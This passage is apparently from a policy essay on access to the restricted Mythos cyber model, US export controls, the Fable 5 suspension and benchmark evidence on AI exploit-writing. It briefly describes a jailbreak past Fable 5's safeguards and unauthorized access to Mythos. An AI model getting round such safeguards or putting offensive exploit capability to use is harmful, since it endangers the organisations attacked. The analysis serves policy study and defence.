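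However, the calculation counts flaws, and an intruder needs only one way in. The 3,600 organisations that installed the patch may each have ten serious flaws in their own code, like the company in the example. Outsiders usually cannot help with those flaws because outsiders do not have the code. A hospital's booking system or a bank's payment software stays unexamined until somebody inside the organisation gets a capable model or hires a firm that has one. Organisations can also have weaknesses outside their code, such as configuration errors and reused passwords. Outside testers, who considered both common in real organisations, tried Mythos Preview on simulated networks that contained them, and it completed attacks on some of those networks. A patch from Apple or the Linux Foundation would not remove a reused password. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is Here* makes a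 similar objection, that fixing the code and fixing the problem "are not the same thing", though it accepts that Glasswing buys time.

Organisations also have to install patches, and in the example 6,400 have not. They may be worse off than before, since the patch shows attackers where to look. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview only the public reference number of a known flaw and a pointer to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit unaided. They estimated that such work had previously taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. One exploit works against all 6,400 organisations, so leverage helps the attacker too.

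Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this danger and urged organisations to switch on automatic updates and treat security fixes as urgent. At the event with Amodei on May 5, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said people used to have a week or two to install a patch, but "now you say it's got to be like minutes". Few hospitals or water utilities could work that fast. Until they installed a patch, they would depend on the monitoring and blocking in OpenAI's "security flywheel". Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both Anthropic partners, do this work.

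Glasswing's participants used the model on their own systems as well as on shared software. The internet company Cloudflare reported in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) that it ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. JPMorgan Chase used it to stress-test internal systems and coordinated with vendors and other companies on the findings, according to Quartz (2026). Safer code benefits these companies' customers, but the choice of participants matters because competitors without the model can't use it to check their own code.

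### Favouritism, commercial advantage and publicity

OpenAI's Fouad Matin was referring to this choice when he objected to companies "picking winners and losers". Banks outside the United States had a more specific grievance, because many European and British banks still had no access in July, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*. Harriet Rees, chief information officer of the British bank Starling, told Reuters that the main banks in Britain with access were regional operations of American lenders. She proposed that Britain build up its own AI capabilities.

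Anthropic's defence is that it chose partners that many people depend on. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* describes them as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people rely on. Anthropic also supported small defenders by giving money to open-source foundations and letting maintainers apply for access. Carlini and colleagues advised everyone left out to start at once with models already on sale, and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. They thought a company that had never used AI to look for flaws could probably find hundreds. By July Anthropic had added 150 organisations in 15 countries and had given the restricted model to Japan's largest banks.

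This answer works well for Apple or the Linux Foundation, whose patches reach everyone, but less well for JPMorgan Chase. It was the only bank among the launch partners, and few other organisations run its software. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a successful attack on such a large bank would hurt the whole economy, but the same is true of large banks in London and Frankfurt. It would have helped if Anthropic had published its criteria for choosing partners.

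The charge of commercial advantage is harder to settle. Participants who came to depend on the model would become paying customers once their credits ran out. They could use it through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners were also sales channels. Lichtenberg wrote that Anthropic saw the financial sector as a key customer and as a way to sell its models to companies elsewhere. The appearance with Dimon came at the end of several days of Anthropic announcements aimed at Wall Street.

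Amodei replies that withholding the model hurt Anthropic commercially. That is believable, because the company could have sold its best model to anyone and instead sold it to almost nobody. But Anthropic may have lost sales in the spring while gaining the trust of some very large customers for later. The $100 million is also in usage credits, which presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million in cash to supply.

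Within a week of the launch, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that the announcement was "very much a PR play by Anthropic—and it worked", and that many reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. He suspected OpenAI of wanting some of the same attention. But he had no doubt that the danger was real, and he thought that people who were alarmed were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing.

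Sam Altman went further when he discussed Mythos on *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast. According to Neowin, he accused Anthropic of marketing by fear and also suggested that it was offering protection only to customers it had picked. Altman had an interest in criticising a rival, but people who did not work for competitors were also suspicious. In June Epoch AI reviewed the claim that Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics supported that claim by pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of security tests.

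A broader version of the dispute continued into the autumn. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the technology is. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disagreed in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointing out that experts with no ties to AI companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He was writing about AI risk in general, and the leaders' early warnings tell us little about one security model. But his point about independent experts does apply to Mythos, because Schneier had nothing to gain from Anthropic's sales and the British AI Security Institute found in its own tests that the model was a step up from earlier ones.

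Anthropic's announcement could be both good marketing and accurate, but outsiders mostly could not check it in April because Anthropic kept the details of unpatched flaws secret to protect users. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the one Anthropic held in April. Until then, the hash proves only that Anthropic had some file, which the researchers conceded could be empty. They promised to release each document once the disclosure process was over, at most 135 days after they had reported the flaw. For flaws reported by the day of the launch, that meant August 20 at the latest.

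## Two other positions: government approval, and fewer barriers for defenders

Both companies assumed that a model's developer would vet its users. US officials came to want a say in the vetting. Many security professionals cared less about who chose the users than about how many defenders lacked access. Between April and July 2026, the government intervened in releases by both companies, and the results give some evidence on each view.

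### The case for government approval

A government knows things about attackers that a company does not. Its intelligence agencies track what foreign hacking units can do and what they still find difficult, which helps them judge how much a given model would help those units. Even after testing its model thoroughly, a developer has to guess who would try to steal it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, relies on this kind of government knowledge. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

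Agencies also need computing power to run these models. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April, and if Anthropic was short of capacity, each new customer could have slowed the agency's work. An official could reasonably want national defence served first, but a contract reserving capacity for the NSA would ensure that without giving the government a veto over other customers.

Public accountability is probably the best of the three reasons. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an essay on the national security law site Just Security, calls Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos reasonable but objects that no regulator could have required it. The next developer might release a similar model immediately, or make it open-weight. The essay proposes a law that would let a regulator test a finished model and pause its release if it crossed a threshold set in advance, much as bank regulators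 run stress tests. Developers could still train and refine models freely before offering them widely.

Trump's order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, so government involvement need not mean that fewer defenders get access. OpenAI had promised to reach much the same small defenders through intermediaries.

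### The case for fewer barriers

Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, stated the opposing view in SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*: "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." If a rule keeps a hospital's security team from using a model, the team will obey it, but a criminal can turn to a stolen account or an open-weight model. On this view, any barrier hinders defenders more than attackers, whether a company or a government imposes it.

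Capdevielle's argument is much weaker if the restricted model is much better than what attackers can get elsewhere, because the barrier then hinders them a good deal too. Most security professionals who criticised the government in June wanted whoever imposed a restriction to show that it was needed. They did not ask for an end to all restrictions.

Defenders outside the United States needed approval from both Anthropic and the US government. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that the European Union pressed Anthropic to give key European firms access, and that Anthropic was willing but the White House refused. Excluding these firms also hurts Americans, who would benefit if a German bank found a flaw in software that both countries use.

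Security researchers had fought US export rules before. Fortune's *Fix this code* (2026) recounts their campaign in the 1990s against controls on strong encryption. In 1995, the cryptographer Adam Back printed encryption code on T-shirts, with a notice on the back saying that the shirt was a munition and could not leave the country, and encouraged people to wear them across the border.

### The objection to a larger Glasswing

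On April 29, the day OpenAI published its action plan, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, which would have raised the total from roughly 50 to 120. An administration official confirmed the objection to Bloomberg that night, and The Edge Singapore carried Bloomberg's report.

Officials opposed the expansion for two reasons, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. They feared misuse, and more so after members of a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was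 among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals. Anthropic had signed deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more, but it would take time to arrive.

Anthropic denied the second point. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, adding that the company was in "collaborative conversations" with the government about bringing in more organisations. Neither side published figures, and Anthropic had an interest in denying a shortage. But by mid-June Glasswing had about 200 members, according to SC Media, well above the number that had worried officials, so any shortage in April does not seem to have lasted.

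Anthropic complied with the refusal, although the LessWrong essay questions whether the White House had the legal power to issue it. The essay also cites the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who thought this refusal did little harm but warned that informal decisions like it can be worse than formal regulation because they favour companies with connections. A company that fails a published test can at least see what to change. The essay itself prefers a formal process run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which already had agreements to examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers. Until then, CAISI's tests had carried no consequences.

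The White House was also in an awkward position to judge Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk. In late April the government was both Anthropic's customer and its opponent in court, and it was also deciding who else could be a customer. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that access restrictions can serve as political leverage over companies and should be scrutinised for that reason as well as on technical grounds.

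### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

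Three days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

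Lutnick wrote that the danger was diversion, meaning that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models. He did not explain what had made this more likely since the launch. Anthropic understood the jailbreak to be the trigger. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it. The Commerce Department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. Such letters do not require the sign-off that a licence application does.

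The legal basis was uncertain. Trump's order of June 2 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the department imposed a licence requirement anyway, under a 2018 export control law. According to Reuters, the department had never used that power before, and specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

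Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that if one such jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

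Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on June 14. It had over 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. Signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos, a former NSA official responsible for AI, and Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs Socket. Socket was one of the first companies to receive OpenAI's credits for defensive work, so support did not come only from people close to Anthropic.

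The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled code review, which defenders do every day, and that Chinese open-weight models were a few months behind the best American ones. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions only "to the minimal extent necessary to ensure the safety of the American public". Stamos also worried that "they've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", as quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

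SC Media quoted two critics who found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the directive, accused some signatories of playing down an offensive capability that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, cofounder of the security startup Embroidery, noted that lifting the ban would still leave most defenders without Mythos, because Glasswing was exclusive. Korman has a point, because the letter defended access to Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked much security work, and to Mythos 5, which few defenders could use.

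### The terms of return

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of over 100 approved US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Their foreign employees could use it too (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1.

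Some websites wrongly reported that Fable 5 returned on June 18. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls were lifted on June 30 and access returned on July 1. Lutnick's June 30 announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter", which would have made little sense if they had ended 12 days earlier. One of the sites, Tech Jacks Solutions, corrected its report and confirmed that both models were still offline on June 22, though a label on the corrected page still said the shutdown lasted six days. After three days of public use, Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days.

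Lutnick listed the conditions in a letter that Reuters saw. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet the conditions.

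Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had suspended a model whose original safeguards its own testing centre rated highly.

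When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations and was still negotiating over access for Glasswing's international partners. Losing access had weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

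### OpenAI's turn, and an unpublished framework

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time Washington had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company told the government about the partners' participation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman had described stronger control to his staff, saying the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, two weeks after the request became known.

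The arrangement that followed Trump's June order is voluntary. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners with officials. But few developers would have treated the arrangement as optional after what had happened to Anthropic, and Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use it.

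Dario Amodei had guessed that rivals were only one to three months behind Anthropic. If he was right, a government review lasting the full thirty days would use up between a third and all of that lead before the first bank or software maker received the model.

In early August the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) noted that the public would not learn which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

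### Four ways to decide

Glasswing is an example of a company using its own judgement, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber comes closest to using published criteria. The events of June show government approval in practice. Nobody had tried the independent body that Anthropic suggested in April, so the last row of the table is a guess.

| Who or what decides | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Reach abroad |
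|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company judgement | Quick for 50 partners, impractical for thousands | Knows the model best, knows less about foreign attackers | Weak, with no published criteria for choosing partners | Possible, but many European and British banks were still waiting in July |
| Published criteria | Quick once automated | Good at checking identity, poor at judging intent | Applicants can read the rules, but the company writes them | Potentially the widest |
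| Government approval | Hours to suspend a model, weeks to restore it | Has secret intelligence, depends on developers for knowledge of the model | Congress can question officials, but the threshold is classified | Poor so far |
| Independent body | Probably slow to set up | Depends on its staff and on access to secrets | Could publish its reasons and hear appeals | Good if several countries take part |

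In practice, government approval did not do much better on accountability than the companies, though it should be the most accountable option because voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. The Commerce Department acted by private letter, and the White House kept its framework secret. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should be scrutinising the bureau's policies. Kessler at least had to answer their questions in public, while there is no comparable hearing for a hospital that one of the companies turns down.

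The statute proposed in Just Security's essay would solve much of this by setting the threshold in advance and limiting the regulator to pausing a release. It would do little for foreign defenders, such as a bank in Frankfurt, because an American regulator answers to Americans. An international body could represent that bank, but governments would probably be reluctant to give it the intelligence that makes their own judgement valuable.

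The best choice probably depends on what the defender is asking for. When a verified user wants fewer refusals from a model the public already has, published criteria seem good enough, and sending thousands of such requests through a government office would waste time. The choice is harder for a new model far more capable than anything attackers can obtain. In that case, government review informed by intelligence about foreign attackers is worth some delay, provided the reviewers work to a deadline and have to give reasons.

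### What each company accepted

Anthropic accepted the most. It dropped or postponed its April expansion when the White House objected, and it obeyed the June directive while disputing it. To get its models back, it promised designated agencies earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the agencies could test both before a broad release. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Since October, the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program has included a US government review. Anthropic still wants the government's power written into law and applied equally to all leading developers.

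OpenAI had already agreed in April to take guidance from the White House. In June it let officials limit a launch, but wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and partners abroad, among others. By July Altman was more positive. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), he welcomed government testing of new models, with conditions on how the process worked. He also acknowledged that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, but did not say what they were.

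## How far the restricted models exceeded those already available

The case for releasing Mythos Preview to a small group first depends heavily on how far it exceeded the models already on sale, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic called the difference a leap in April, while the security professionals who wrote to Lutnick in June called such models "not uniquely good". The evidence mostly supports Anthropic on writing exploits, but the sceptics have a much better case on finding flaws.

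### Anthropic's evidence from April

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview mainly on zero-days, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has reported. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked the reports and threw out the trivial ones.

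Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could inspect very few of them, because most had no patch yet. Security experts hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. This suggests the model's severity ratings are reliable, but the total number of flaws it found doesn't show how much better it was than its predecessor.

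Anthropic's best examples of flaws that earlier checks had missed are the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service relies on. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it. Mythos Preview found the flaw, along with several other important ones, in several hundred runs that cost about $10,000. Old flaws are not necessarily dangerous, though, and the researchers thought the FFmpeg one would be hard to exploit.

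Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. The model reads a description of a flaw and must write an input that crashes the program. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Epoch AI later used an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which almost halves the gap. Epoch AI also considers the test essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the test allows.

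The Firefox comparison is much more striking. Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and another 29 that got partway.

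These exploits ran in a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, a barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6's few successes "crude" for the same reason. So the experiment shows a huge difference between the models, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have taken over 181 real computers. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had also written a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, but the details were still secret in April.

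Another of their tests measured both skills. They ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could cause. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, a little over twice the 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 caused. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

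### Harder tests of exploit writing

When Anthropic announced the model, no public benchmark for writing exploits was hard enough to measure it. Academic researchers published two harder benchmarks within weeks, and in May Cheng and colleagues reported the results.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives both the flawed version and the patch, so it does not have to find the flaw itself. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 to run code of its choice. No other model did this with the standard set-up, though one did it on two flaws with its developer's own tooling. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

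ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched vulnerabilities and a two-hour limit for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Mythos Preview failed on most of the tasks even though the testers had switched off several standard defences. However, ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws can be exploited in the intended way, which would mean Mythos Preview exploited roughly a quarter of those.

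### The British government's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no stake in either company's sales, and it tested both companies' models on the same tasks. Its simpler tests are "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the hardest level GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference between the top two is within the margin of error. (In April the AI Security Institute had itself put Mythos Preview at 73%, which gives some idea of how much these averages move.)

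The simulated 32-step attack on a company network is more demanding. The model starts without any passwords and must move through about 20 machines to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. After GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack almost as often as Mythos Preview had, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

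That conclusion rested partly on AISI's tests of an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its training was complete. Glasswing's partners received a newer, stronger version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

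Ten attempts are still very few. If the two models were equally good at the company network, chance alone would give Mythos Preview a lead at least this large nearly one time in five. The results also depend on how much computing the tester uses. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven earlier models, found that they progressed by a similar amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

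AISI's simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. Nobody is watching for intruders, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. It also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say how it would do against a well-defended one. It is therefore less certain that the model could attack JPMorgan Chase than a school district or a small hospital, whose network may resemble the simulation.

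### Whether Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploits. It thought many people had missed this because the first comparisons used the early checkpoint or tests that were nearly saturated.

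Its conclusions about finding flaws were far less certain, because there was no good unsaturated benchmark for that. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. A much better model may explain the rise, but Glasswing's credits had probably also paid for much more searching than usual, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

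Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than in curl, a tool for transferring data. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, had it scanned with the model and got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms. He saw no sign that the model found more than earlier AI tools had. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a penetration tester's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world and offers attackers relatively little to work with. In Firefox, 271 of the 423 security fixes in April came from Mythos Preview's findings.

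Mythos Preview found 271 more flaws in Firefox after Opus 4.6 had already searched the browser and Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 real bugs from that search. The easiest flaws were presumably gone by then, which makes the 271 stronger evidence than it first appears. Neither figure comes with a budget, so extra spending could explain part of the difference.

According to the essay, the security company XBOW, which Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview, also found it substantially better than GPT-5.5 at identifying flaws in websites from their code alone. XBOW noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes.

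Users mostly said the model saved them time. One said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that it could work from vaguer instructions than its predecessors and still find more. Anthony Grieco of Cisco said it scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. Epoch AI attributes the reduction in false alarms partly to the model's ability to write exploits, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had not found any new kinds of flaw.

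### Attempts to find the same flaws with other models

Sceptics used models available to anyone to try to find the flaws Anthropic had published. Most worked on the OpenBSD flaw and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The FreeBSD flaw let an attacker take over a server through the network, and Mythos Preview had found it and written an exploit for it without human help.

The replication that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the faulty code, added some background and asked eight small, cheap models whether it was secure. All eight, including one that can run on a home graphics card, recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though the question pointed the models to the comparison in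 the code where the problem lay.

Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than searching a whole program, because somebody has already done most of the searching. Being asked about the code also suggests that something is wrong with it, so a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks. Almost all real code is fine. If one of 35,000 files contains a serious flaw, a model that always spots it but raises a false alarm on 2% of the others gives the user one real report and about 700 false ones.

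In a follow-up suggested by a reader, Fort gave six of the models the FreeBSD code with the flaw already repaired, three times each. Four of them still reported a vulnerability in at least two of the three runs. Fort stated that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish, but people who cited him often left that out.

Other replications removed some of the help:

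- Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each. It gave them first the whole file and then only the faulty function. Semgrep sells code-scanning software.
- Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* had Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 divide each file into parts and then examined each part separately. Vidoc also sells security software.
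- The security researcher clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran two small open-weight models over about 50 FreeBSD files.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The faulty code, with background | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The whole file | No complete answer in 40 runs | No complete answer in 40 runs |
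| Semgrep | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got part of the cause in all 8 runs each | At most 4 complete answers in 40 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The whole file, in parts | Both models, 3 of 3 runs | Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| clearbluejar | About 50 files | Neither model's first list included it | Not tested |

Semgrep marked the models' answers strictly. In its easier FreeBSD test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 named the right function every time, which would be enough to send a human expert to the right place. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. Since the model and the flaw were the same, the difference probably lies in how the testers set up the search. *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK government's account of its own trials, similarly concludes that many leading and near-leading models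 are about equally good at scanning code if the surrounding system is well designed.

clearbluejar's experiment shows what a weaker model costs its user. One of the two models produced 30 supposedly confirmed findings. clearbluejar read all 30 and found a single real defect, which was not the flaw he was looking for. In repeated runs on the right file, the same model recognised the famous flaw 17 times out of 18, so it was capable of finding it. Adding a step that asked whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw cut the list from 30 to five.

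All of these testers knew roughly where to look. Fort's second experiment is the best reply to that objection. In *System Over Model*, Fort ran one of OpenAI's smallest and cheapest models over the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The run produced hundreds of candidate flaws, and his team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Some were real and previously unreported, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD had not yet decided. Computing for the whole project cost less than $100. Fort acknowledged that such a simple method would miss many of the more complicated flaws that AISLE had found before.

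According to flyingpenguin's *Got Local?*, Niels Provos went further, using older commercial and open-weight models in his own system to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw and find new flaws for $30 to $150 per program. He had an advantage with the OpenBSD flaw because he wrote the faulty code in 1998.

The replications show that in April a skilled team could find many serious flaws without Mythos Preview, and that small open-weight models could help. They do not show that a beginner could do it, because each tester used expertise to set up the tests or sort the results. They also barely tested the exploit results. Fort asked models how they would attack FreeBSD but did not have them build a working exploit, and Vidoc did not try to reproduce the exploit.

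AISLE and Vidoc have a commercial interest in this debate, because both sell systems that customers will value more if the model matters less. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also reports that Bruce Schneier, who relied on AISLE's research when he dismissed Mythos as marketing hype, advises the company. However, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts five vulnerabilities credited to AISLE and one to Anthropic in the April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software that secures much of the web.

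CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* also objects that countries with major signals intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, and Mythos only makes them cheaper. If so, withholding the model did little to stop the most dangerous states. It would still have hindered criminals who cannot afford a team of specialists, and there are many more of them than there are such states.

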